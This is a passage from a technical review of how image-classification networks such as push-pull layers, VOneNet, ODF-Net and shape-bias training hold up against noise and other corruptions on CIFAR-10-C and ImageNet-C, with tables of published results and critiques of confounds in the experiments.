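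In *Multi-Scale Unrectified Push-Pull with Channel Attention for Enhanced Corruption Robustness* (2025), Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues put push-pull layers in the first third of a ResNet-20 and a DenseNet-40, trained the networks on clean images with flips and crops, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. In their main variant, they removed the two ReLUs and added channel attention, which multiplies each feature map by a learned weight that depends on the image. In the ResNet-20, accuracy over the four noise types rose from 60.4% to 66.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.5%. In the DenseNet-40, noise accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.5% to 74.2%.

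Without the ReLUs, and leaving aside the attention weights, the formula becomes (k + α·k↑h) ∗ I, a single ordinary convolution with a larger filter. Adding an enlarged copy of a filter to the filter itself makes it broader, which should make it less sensitive to noise in single pixels, although Ranabhat and colleagues describe the operation as sharpening. If so, their results suggest that the larger filter accounts for much of the layer's noise robustness. However, they introduced attention at the same time as the linear subtraction, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

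These experiments also do not test whether the original gain replicates, because all the networks compared have push-pull layers, with no ordinary ResNet-20 trained with the same recipe as a baseline. Their clean accuracy, between 74% and 84%, is far below the 91.7% that Strisciuglio and colleagues got from a ResNet-20 with a push-pull layer. The short training, 120 epochs with batches of 2,048 images, may be one reason.

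### VOneNet

A push-pull layer still learns its filters. VOneNet fixes them in advance. Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), started from an observation about 30 ImageNet networks. The better a network's internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in a macaque's V1, the more accurate it was under weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. They then replaced the first block of a network with a simulation of V1, called the VOneBlock, and trained the rest as usual. The VOneBlock has three stages:

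1. A bank of 512 fixed filters reads the image. Each is a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out toward its edges.
2. Half of the channels imitate simple cells, and half imitate complex cells. Both are types of V1 neuron.
3. Random noise perturbs every output, in training and at test time.

A trained 1×1 convolution then reduces the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network expects.

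A Gabor filter multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped envelope:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πf·x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are positions across and along the stripes, f is the number of stripes per unit of distance, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σₓ and σᵧ set the size of the envelope. Dapello and colleagues drew orientations, stripe widths and envelope sizes at random from distributions measured in V1 neurons. Each filter takes one colour channel as input and fits in a 25×25 window, compared with 7×7 for a ResNet-50's first layer.

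The filter multiplies the noise variance by about 1/(8πσₓσᵧ), so larger filters remove more noise. With σₓ = σᵧ = 2 pixels, the factor is about 0.01, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.01. Stripes that match the filter and have an amplitude of 0.10 produce a response of about 0.05, five times the remaining noise. Doubling both σₓ and σᵧ halves the remaining noise, so the response is ten times as large as the noise.

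The filters also leave out the finest detail. Dapello and colleagues treat a 224-pixel image as covering 8 degrees of the visual field and limit the filters to 5.6 cycles per degree, or one cycle every five pixels. Only about an eighth of the energy of white noise lies at or below that frequency, and a learned stem can also respond to the higher frequencies that hold the rest.

A simple cell's response is the filter's output after a ReLU. A complex cell combines the outputs C₁ and C₂ of two filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle, and its response is √((C₁² + C₂²)/2). For a striped input, this response stays the same when the stripes move sideways. But squaring also turns noise of either sign into a positive response. If both outputs contain only independent noise of standard deviation s, the complex cell's mean response is 0.89s, more than twice a simple cell's 0.40s.

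The randomness imitates real neurons, whose spike counts vary between viewings of the same image with a variance equal to the mean. The VOneBlock scales its outputs to match spike counts over 25 milliseconds and adds independent Gaussian noise whose variance equals the output. At the average response to an image, 0.324 spikes, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57. This is larger than the signal in a single unit, so later layers have to combine many units to extract information about the image.

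### VOneNet's results on ImageNet-C

Dapello and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet three times with the VOneBlock and three times without it. The figures below are accuracies in percent. The ordinary ResNet-50's results on noise are close to those Rusak and colleagues reported for their own ResNet-50, so the baseline is sound.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | With VOneBlock | Change in points |
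|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.6 | 71.7 | −3.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.6 | 34.6 | +5.0 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 33.4 | +5.5 |
| Impulse noise | 24.5 | 31.9 | +7.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 | +9.6 |
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 | +16.3 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 61.0 | +5.9 |
| Snow | 30.1 | 25.2 | −4.9 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 | −10.3 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 | −13.5 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 38.8 | 40.0 | +1.2 |

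Accuracy across the three noise types rose from 27.3% to 33.3%. Mean accuracy over all 15 corruptions barely changed, because losses on seven of them, especially fog and contrast, offset most of the gains on the others. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter had a similar trade-off.

For noise alone, the VOneBlock compares poorly with smoothing filters in a ResNet-50's downsampling layers. The filters raised accuracy on noise by about seven points in Rusak and colleagues' tests and did not reduce clean accuracy in Zhang's. The VOneBlock raised accuracy on noise by six points but lowered clean accuracy by almost four. It helped most against adversarial attacks, raising accuracy from 16.4% to 51.1%.

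### Removing one part at a time

Dapello and colleagues then trained versions of the network with one part of the VOneBlock removed or changed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the network with the complete VOneBlock. Corruption accuracy is the mean over all 15 corruption types.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Clean | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
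| No random activity | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No filters for broad stripes | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not as in V1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Removing the random activity made the network more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Without it, clean accuracy was about 74.3% and mean corruption accuracy about 41.5%, compared with 75.6% and 38.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The gain on corrupted images therefore came from the fixed filters and cell responses. However, removing the randomness eliminated almost nine tenths of the improvement against adversarial attacks.

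Simple cells mattered most for corrupted images. Complex cells added nothing on these images, which is consistent with their larger positive response to pure noise, although the ablation doesn't test this explanation.

Leaving out the filters for fine stripes, those with a cycle shorter than 14 pixels, improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially on noise and blur. It also lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points, in addition to the loss already caused by the VOneBlock.

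### How closely must the filters match V1?

Drawing the VOneBlock's filter settings evenly removed its whole 1.2-point improvement in mean corruption accuracy (last row of the ablation table). The network then scored about 38.9% on corrupted images, the same as the ordinary ResNet-50. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs. The mean over 15 corruptions is weak evidence about noise, though, and a Gabor filter's noise gain depends only on its area, whether or not any neuron has the same settings.

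The most direct test on CIFAR-10 is by Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2022), who put fixed banks of biologically inspired filters in front of convolutional networks. They found that Gabor filters in particular made the networks more tolerant of noise. ODF-Net, a shortened ResNet, also uses fixed filters, which detect edges.

Another candidate comes from earlier in the visual pathway. Neurons in the retina and in the relay between the eye and V1 respond to a spot of light at the centre of their field and are less active when light falls around it. Neuroscientists model this as a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped average minus a wider one. Such a filter resists noise only if its centre is wide enough. A filter that subtracts the mean of the eight surrounding pixels from a single pixel has a noise gain of 1 + 1/8, or 1.125. One that subtracts the mean of the 16 pixels around a 3×3 block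 from the mean of that block has a gain of 1/9 + 1/16, or 0.17. Both give a response of 1 to a bright spot that fills the centre.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of pre-cortical processing to the front of a network. Its VOneNets for Tiny ImageNet leave out the random activity of the original. They also halve the stride of the Gabor filters, because the feature maps would otherwise become too small. CIFAR-10 images are only half as wide as those in Tiny ImageNet, so an unmodified VOneBlock would fit them even less well.

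*Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) discusses a network by Kang and colleagues with fixed V1-like filters in its first layer. After training on photographs, the network also recognized sketches well, which conventional networks did not. This is evidence of better generalization across image styles, but without noise tests it is unclear how the network would handle grainy photographs.

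### Is noise inside a network still clean training?

The original VOneNet counts as cleanly trained if that means training without noisy images. But its layers after the VOneBlock learn from noisy signals throughout training, much as they would under noise augmentation. The noise is considered part of the architecture because it is added inside the network instead of to the pixels.

In the VOneNet ablation, the version without random activity was trained with no noise at all and was more accurate on corrupted images than the version that had it. Its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 on those images therefore comes from its architecture alone.

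A study from June 2026 shows how far noise inside a network can go toward noise augmentation. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used a small network with three convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They first trained it on clean images, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. Pass clean and corrupted versions of the training images through the network, and record the difference between the two in the activations after the second convolution.
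2. Compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each activation changes and which ones change together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance, rescaled to a chosen strength, to the activations after the second convolution.
4. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones for 10 epochs on clean images.

They compared this "full" noise with two simpler kinds. Diagonal noise keeps each activation's noise strength but drops the correlations, and identity noise has the same strength for every activation. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 4 out of 5, averaged over ten runs.

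| Test corruption | No injected noise | Identity | Diagonal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 62 | 70 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 57 | 69 | 72 | 82 |
| Motion blur | 30 | 29 | 29 | 64 |
| Contrast | 23 | 16 | 18 | 49 |

Full noise raised accuracy by 23 points under Gaussian noise and 25 under impulse noise, but Preble and colleagues shaped it using training images with the same type and strength of corruption as in the test. Suppose the image noise n has variance σ² and the first two layers are roughly linear, with Jacobian J. The noise then changes the activations by about Jn, which has covariance σ²JJᵀ. Full noise has this covariance, apart from its overall strength, so the later layers receive nearly the same input as if the noise were in the images. The method is in effect noise augmentation, even though the retraining uses only clean images.

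Identity noise is the fairer test because its shape is not based on corrupted images. It raised accuracy by three points under Gaussian noise, well within the uncertainty of the experiment, and by 12 points under impulse noise. It appears to have lowered accuracy under contrast changes. Strong injected noise of any kind also lowered accuracy on clean images. Preble and colleagues found that the benefits of full noise carried over poorly from one corruption to another, with Gaussian and impulse noise the main exception. They repeated the method on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, but tested that network only against adversarial attacks.

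Generic randomness also did little for noise robustness in an earlier study. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (2022) compares a detailed simulation of V1 with ordinary CNNs on handwritten digits, both trained on images without noise. The simulation was much more accurate when the test digits contained Gaussian noise. To check whether internal noise explained the difference, the researchers trained the CNNs with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Dropout made no substantial difference to the CNNs' accuracy on noisy digits at any rate they tried.

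## ODF-Net, a shortened ResNet with fixed edge filters

Instead of replacing the first layer, a fixed filter bank can also run beside an ordinary network and join it near the end. In *ODF-Net*, Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) built such a network, trained it on clean CIFAR images and reported its accuracy on all 15 main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C over three random seeds. On noise, it was almost nine points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same clean accuracy. However, the design also removes the deepest part of the ResNet, so it is uncertain whether the fixed filters caused the gain.

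### The two streams

One stream is a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 that stops after its third stage. A ResNet has four stages (groups of residual blocks), and in the CIFAR version every stage after the first halves the height and width of the feature maps. The shortened ResNet-18 therefore ends with 256 maps of 8×8 values instead of the complete network's 512 maps of 4×4.

The other stream starts from a grey version of the image, the mean of the three colour channels. It applies 16 Sobel filters, which are edge detectors for 16 evenly spaced orientations θ. Each is a mixture of two basic filters:

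G(θ) = cos θ · Gx + sin θ · Gy

Gx has the rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1), and Gy is the same filter turned by 90 degrees. Training never changes these weights. The stream takes the absolute values of each filter's responses and divides them by their mean over the image. Learned layers, including five diffusion blocks, then produce 256 maps of 8×8 values. A fusion head of two convolutions combines the two streams before the final classification.

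The Sobel filters do little to suppress noise. Each multiplies the noise variance by 12, though averaging the three colours first cuts the variance to a third. With the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.10), a response in a flat area has a standard deviation of 0.20, half the response to a clean brightness step of 0.1. Combining orientations can't average the noise away, because all 16 responses at a pixel depend on the same two numbers, the Gx and Gy responses. Like a ReLU, the absolute value also turns some of the noise into an upward shift, which is 0.16 in this example.

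Dividing by the mean response should help with contrast changes. Halving an image's contrast halves both the responses and their mean, so the later layers of this stream receive the same input as before.

### One diffusion step on a small patch

Each diffusion block begins with a fixed smoothing step. For a feature map X, it computes

X′ = X + λ · ΔX, with λ = 0.12

At each position, ΔX is the sum of the four nearest neighbours minus four times the value itself, so the step moves every value toward the mean of its neighbours. The step is the same as applying a filter with a weight of 0.52 on the centre and 0.12 on each of the four neighbours.

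Suppose every pixel in a 3×3 patch has a clean value of 1, and noise changes the rows to (1.2, 0.9, 1.1), (0.8, 1.3, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.8, 1.2). The centre's four neighbours add up to 3.4, so ΔX is 3.4 − 4 × 1.3 = −1.8. The new centre is 1.3 − 0.12 × 1.8 ≈ 1.08, so its error falls from 0.30 to 0.08.

This patch is a favourable case. For independent noise, the step has a noise gain of 0.52² + 4 × 0.12² = 0.33, which lowers the noise's standard deviation by 43%. Setting λ to 0.2 would weight all five values equally and lower the noise gain to 0.2. With λ above 0.25, the step would amplify the finest checkerboard pattern instead of shrinking it.

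Patel and colleagues also intend the diffusion to repair contours that noise has broken. The effect of one step on a few simple patterns is easy to calculate:

| Pattern on a background of 0 | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated spike | 1 | 0.52 |
| Point on a straight line one pixel wide | 1 | 0.76 |
| One-pixel gap in such a line | 0 | 0.24 |

The diffusion step weakens an isolated spike more than a line and begins to fill the gap. However, the block then applies learned convolutions to X′ and adds the unsmoothed X to their output, so noise in X can bypass the smoothing. Patel and colleagues did not test a version without the diffusion step, so its contribution is unknown.

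### Results with a ResNet-18

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C in percent, with the standard deviation across the three seeds. CIFAR-10-C accuracy is averaged over the five severities. The accuracy drop is in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-18 | ODF-Net-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.31 ± 0.32 | 86.44 ± 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.39 ± 3.75 | 72.95 ± 1.07 |
| Shot noise | 68.11 ± 3.23 | 76.47 ± 0.77 |
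| Impulse noise | 61.94 ± 2.31 | 69.02 ± 0.74 |
| Noise accuracy (mean of the three) | 64.1 | 72.8 |
| Accuracy drop | 22.2 | 13.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 52.32 ± 3.03 | 69.69 ± 0.50 |
| Contrast | 64.12 ± 0.81 | 71.20 ± 0.92 |
| Fog | 75.60 ± 0.62 | 71.96 ± 0.51 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 70.16 ± 1.20 | 75.97 ± 0.23 |

Accuracy rose by 10.6 points under Gaussian noise, 8.4 under shot noise and 7.1 under impulse noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so these gains reflect a real difference in noise robustness between the two sets of networks.

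The size of the difference is less certain. The baseline's Gaussian score has a standard deviation of 3.75 points over three runs, so a rough 95% interval for the gain is 2 to 19 points. ODF-Net also scores higher on shot and impulse noise, but those gains are measured against the same three baseline networks, so they are not independent confirmation.

ODF-Net's pattern of results across corruptions resembles that of Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter, except under contrast changes. The filter lowered accuracy there, while ODF-Net raised it by seven points, probably because it divides by the mean response. Patel and colleagues say the losses on fog occur because fog is a broad, smooth change that leaves local texture readable. The same is true of a contrast change, so their explanation doesn't account for the different results on fog and contrast.

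### ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100

Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 and with CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the ordinary network's result, then ODF-Net's.

| Test images | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.3 → 84.8 | 62.4 → 62.5 | 59.2 → 62.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2 → 75.4 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 32.4 → 42.4 |
| Shot noise | 65.8 → 78.0 | 40.2 → 43.1 | 38.1 → 47.7 |
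| Impulse noise | 62.7 → 70.8 | 33.9 → 31.8 | 33.2 → 37.0 |
| Noise accuracy | 62.6 → 74.7 | 36.1 → 37.4 | 34.5 → 42.3 |
| Accuracy drop | 23.7 → 10.0 | 26.2 → 25.0 | 24.7 → 20.1 |
| Fog | 75.5 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 45.4 | 43.1 → 43.4 |

The ResNet-50 version gained the most noise accuracy on CIFAR-10, 12 points, but it lost 1.5 points on clean images and 8.5 on fog. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 version gained only 1.3 points. Its accuracy under impulse noise fell by 2.1 points, about two standard deviations of either network's score.

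Impulse noise may be harder for this design because a Sobel filter responds to any abrupt change. At the highest severity, it alters 7% of an image's values, and most of the 16 filters combine 24 values (eight pixels in three colours). About four in five of these filters' responses therefore include at least one altered value.

The ResNet-50 result on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret because clean accuracy also rose, by 3.2 points. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge stream adds useful information. A simpler explanation is that the baseline was undertrained. The ordinary ResNet-50 did worse on clean CIFAR-100 images than the much smaller ResNet-18. A network with 57% fewer weights may learn faster in a short training run.

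### Fusion and gating

Patel and colleagues tested several ways of connecting the two streams in the ResNet-18 version. Fusion passes the edge features on to later layers, either at the end (late) or after the second stage (early). Gating only uses them to weaken parts of the image stream. A learned layer turns the edge features S into a mask M of values between 0 and 1, and the gate changes the image features R to

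(1 − α) · R + α · R · M

where α is a learned number that starts at 0.5. All versions have the shortened ResNet.

| Connection | Clean accuracy | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, no edge stream | 86.3 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Late fusion (ODF-Net-18) | 86.4 | 76.0 ± 0.2 |
| Late fusion, late gate | 86.5 | 76.6 ± 0.3 |
| Late fusion, early gate | 86.5 | 75.6 ± 0.8 |
| Early fusion | 87.3 | 74.6 ± 1.3 |
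| Early fusion, early gate | 87.5 | 75.7 ± 0.3 |
| Early fusion, late gate | 87.3 | 75.6 ± 0.6 |
| Early gate, no fusion | 87.4 | 72.4 ± 0.9 |
| Late gate, no fusion | 86.7 | 72.0 ± 0.7 |

Removing fusion made results 3.6 to 4.0 points worse, which is good evidence that the edge features help when the classifier can use them directly. The evidence is weaker for Patel and colleagues' conclusion that late fusion is the key choice. Early fusion alone was 1.4 points worse, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and with a gate added it was within half a point of ODF-Net-18. Gating made little difference to the versions with late fusion. Patel and colleagues report the ablations only as a mean over 15 corruptions, so the results can't show which connection is best for noise.

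### The missing control

ODF-Net adds an edge stream to its baseline and removes the fourth stage. That stage holds about 8.4 million of a ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights, while the edge stream and fusion head together add only 1.4 million. Patel and colleagues point out this confound and say that a shortened ResNet with the same fusion head but no edge stream is needed to separate the effects of the two changes.

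The versions with a gate and no fusion come closest to such a control. They were about two points more accurate on corrupted images than the full ResNet-18, around a third of ODF-Net's gain. The shortening might account for that third, but this is only a rough estimate because the gates still use the edge features. *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* (2018) found that deeper ResNets trained on clean CIFAR images tended to be more accurate on perturbed ones. This is weak evidence against a benefit from shortening, since those networks varied in the number of layers, not in whether they had a final stage.

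The training recipe is a bigger problem for comparison with other work. Patel and colleagues trained for only 40 epochs, with no crops or flips, and their ResNet-18 reached 86.3% on clean images, about eight points below the ResNet-18 of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10-C for a clean-trained ResNet-18, 3.7 points above the baseline of Patel and colleagues. ODF-Net-18 beats that network by only 2.1 points. For the ResNet-50 versions, the same change of baseline reduces the lead from 5.8 points to 0.8.

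Patel and colleagues also chose each network's checkpoint by its accuracy on the clean test images. This probably had little effect on the difference in noise accuracy, because they didn't use noisy images to choose anything.

### Texture bias as an explanation

Patel and colleagues attribute the gain to shape, since the fixed edge filters preserve the outlines of objects. In their view, ordinary convolutional networks rely on texture (surface patterns such as fur), which noise easily disrupts.

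The idea comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 only 22%. This percentage is called the shape bias. Training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised the network's shape bias to 81%. A network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs had an AlexNet-normalized mCE of 69.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7% for one trained only on ordinary photographs.

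But repainting also makes the training images more varied, which could itself improve robustness. To separate this effect from that of shape, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes with different additions. Shape choices are counted out of 100 images with conflicting shape and texture.

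| Training images | Shape choices | Mean accuracy over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7 |
| Photographs and edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Photographs and repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Photographs and blends of photographs with repainted edge maps | 22 | 79.0 |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape choices but lowered mean accuracy on corrupted images, which is strong evidence that shape bias alone does not make a network robust. Noise may be a partial exception, since the network trained with edge maps scored 67.8% under speckle noise, compared with 61.3% for the one trained on photographs alone. It did worse than the photograph-only network on frost and pixelation. Its training also randomized the mean and spread of its feature maps, so the edges may not account for all of the gain on speckle noise.

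Shape bias can also result from noise robustness rather than cause it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that noise augmentation raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, while Sobel-filtering half of the training images raised it only to 24.8%. They concluded that training data affects the bias much more than architecture does. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training and found that shape bias did not reliably predict robustness to corruptions.

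Researchers still disagree about whether these networks rely mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information from images at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter, but only 28% when they cut the images into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that such changes destroy different amounts of useful information. At matched levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion, which suggests that texture matters more. The original test images are also questionable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*,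 found that when networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

Patel and colleagues did not measure shape bias. Their evidence for the shape explanation is that ODF-Net's deeper activations change less than the ResNet-18's between clean and corrupted images. They measured this for one seed and averaged it over all 15 corruptions. Smoothing would also make activations more stable, so the result doesn't favour the shape explanation over this simpler one.

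### Promoting shape through the loss

In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the same premise but mostly changed the training objective. They tested two methods separately in a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with crops and flips.

The frequency method replaces the first three convolutions with a layer that, during training, applies the same filters to its normal input and to a blurred copy. An added loss penalizes the squared difference between the two results. The layer passes on only the normal result, so in the finished network it is an ordinary convolution, and any effect of the method must come from the loss.

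The contrastive method keeps the ordinary layers and adds a loss that pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes. Ranabhat and colleagues also tested a network with push-pull layers for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points.

| ResNet-18 version | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Speckle | Noise accuracy | Drop |
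|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 45.1 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
| Frequency loss | 84.2 | 44.8 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 34.6 |
| Contrastive loss | 86.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 35.1 |
| Push-pull layers | 82.6 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 17.1 |

Neither loss improved noise accuracy. The frequency loss left accuracy under Gaussian, shot and speckle noise almost unchanged and lowered it by 7.5 points under impulse noise. It raised accuracy on blurred images by about two points, as expected from a loss that compares normal and blurred inputs. Its effect on noise may be weak because a network can lower this loss by shrinking its filter weights, which reduces the difference between the results for the two inputs, and batch normalization then restores the scale.

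The push-pull layers raised noise accuracy by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. This supports the earlier results of Strisciuglio and colleagues, because here the comparison includes an ordinary network. But Ranabhat and colleagues do not report the variation across seeds, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The ordinary ResNet-18 in this table averaged 50.5% over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, almost 14 points below the ordinary ResNet-18 of Patel and colleagues, even though its clean accuracy was only 1.5 points lower and Patel worked on both papers. The gap in noise accuracy is larger than ODF-Net's gain of 8.7 points. One known difference between the training recipes is that only Ranabhat and colleagues used crops and flips, and nobody has tested whether ODF-Net keeps its advantage when trained with them.

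## Network size and pruning

ODF-Net-18 was more accurate on noisy images than a ResNet-18, although it lacks the stage that holds three quarters of the ResNet's weights. This raises the question of how much a network's size contributes to noise robustness. Researchers can study this by comparing small and large networks, or by pruning a network, which means setting some of its weights to zero and usually retraining the rest.

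### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven ImageNet networks trained only on clean images. They published AlexNet's raw errors under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (88.6%, 89.4% and 92.3%), so readers can convert the other networks' normalized errors back into accuracy under noise. The normalized errors are whole numbers, so the converted accuracies are precise to about half a percentage point.

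| Network | Clean accuracy | Noise accuracy | Accuracy drop | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 10 | 47 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2 | 5 | 54 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 12 | 57 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 17 | 55 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 24 | 50 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 20 | 50 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
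| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 26 | 50 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

All the later networks except SqueezeNet have a lower mCE than AlexNet, but they all lose more accuracy points to noise, partly because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. The two ResNets are a better comparison. Going from 18 to 50 layers raised both clean and noise accuracy by about six points and left the drop unchanged, so the extra depth made the network more accurate in general but no more resistant to noise.

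SqueezeNet was designed to match AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the weights. It is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but only half as accurate on noisy ones. The two networks also differ in layout, so SqueezeNet's smaller size may not be why it does worse on noisy images.

In Strisciuglio and colleagues' push-pull experiments on CIFAR-10, the baseline ResNets' accuracy on noisy images showed no trend between 20 and 56 layers. A baseline DenseNet gained almost 12 points when it grew from 40 to 100 layers, then lost two when each layer added 24 channels instead of 12. Only the gain is clearly larger than chance variation.

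### Dense connections and multiple scales

Some designs did better than expected from their clean accuracy. ResNeXt splits the convolution in each residual block into parallel branches and adds their outputs. Multigrid networks and MSDNets process fine and coarse versions of the image in parallel in every layer. CondenseNet is a smaller DenseNet with grouped convolutions and pruned filters.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
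|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |
| MSDNet | 75.4 | 73.6 | |
| Multigrid network | 75.4 | 73.3 | |
| CondenseNet | 73.7 | 80.8 | |
| CondenseNet, pruned further | 71.1 | 84.6 | |

DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite being less accurate on clean images, so better clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. The larger network in each pair did even better. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that more capacity and redundancy help networks stay stable on corrupted images. Consistent with this conclusion, CondenseNets did worse than DenseNets, and worse still when pruned further.

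MSDNet and the Multigrid network have the same clean accuracy and almost the same mCE, but the Multigrid network was noticeably better on noise than both MSDNet and the ResNets. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that it can suppress pixel noise because it processes high-level features together with fine detail. If a network makes its coarse copy by averaging, that step alone would also reduce the noise.

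### Can extra width average out noise?

It is tempting to think that a wider layer averages away noise because it has more channels. That works only if the channels carry different noise. Suppose two filters with weights w₁ and w₂ read the same pixels, each with independent noise of variance σ². The covariance of their outputs is

σ² · (w₁ · w₂)

A second copy of a filter has exactly the same output noise as the first, so averaging the two changes nothing. Filters with perpendicular weight vectors have independent noise, but a 3×3 stem can have at most 27 of them because each filter reads only 27 values (nine pixels in three colours). The usual Wide ResNet keeps its stem at 16 channels however wide the rest of the network is, and all later layers depend on those 16 noisy maps. Extra width can help the later layers combine the maps better, but it can't lower the noise in them.

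*The Price of Robustness* (2026) tests width in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. It measures class stability, which reflects how far images lie from the decision boundary. When training stopped at 99% accuracy on the training images, part of the expected increase in stability with width was missing. The narrowest networks needed up to seven epochs to reach that accuracy and the widest only two, and the shorter training left the wide networks with smaller margins. When every network trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range, up to 16,384 units per layer.

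According to the linear account, classifiers make fewer errors in noise when images lie farther from the decision boundary, so this is indirect evidence that width helps. But these networks have no convolutions, and the experiment did not include CIFAR-10-C.

### Pruning during training

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned a ResNet-50 while it trained on ImageNet for about 90 epochs. Their method, gradual magnitude pruning, works as follows:

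1. Start training with all the weights.
2. At regular intervals, set the weights closest to zero to zero.
3. Keep updating the deleted weights, so that one deleted by mistake can return.
4. Raise the deleted share step by step until it reaches the target.

The standard schedule deletes most of the weights early. The share still to be deleted shrinks with the cube of the remaining time, so with a target of 90%, about 79% of the weights have been deleted halfway through pruning.

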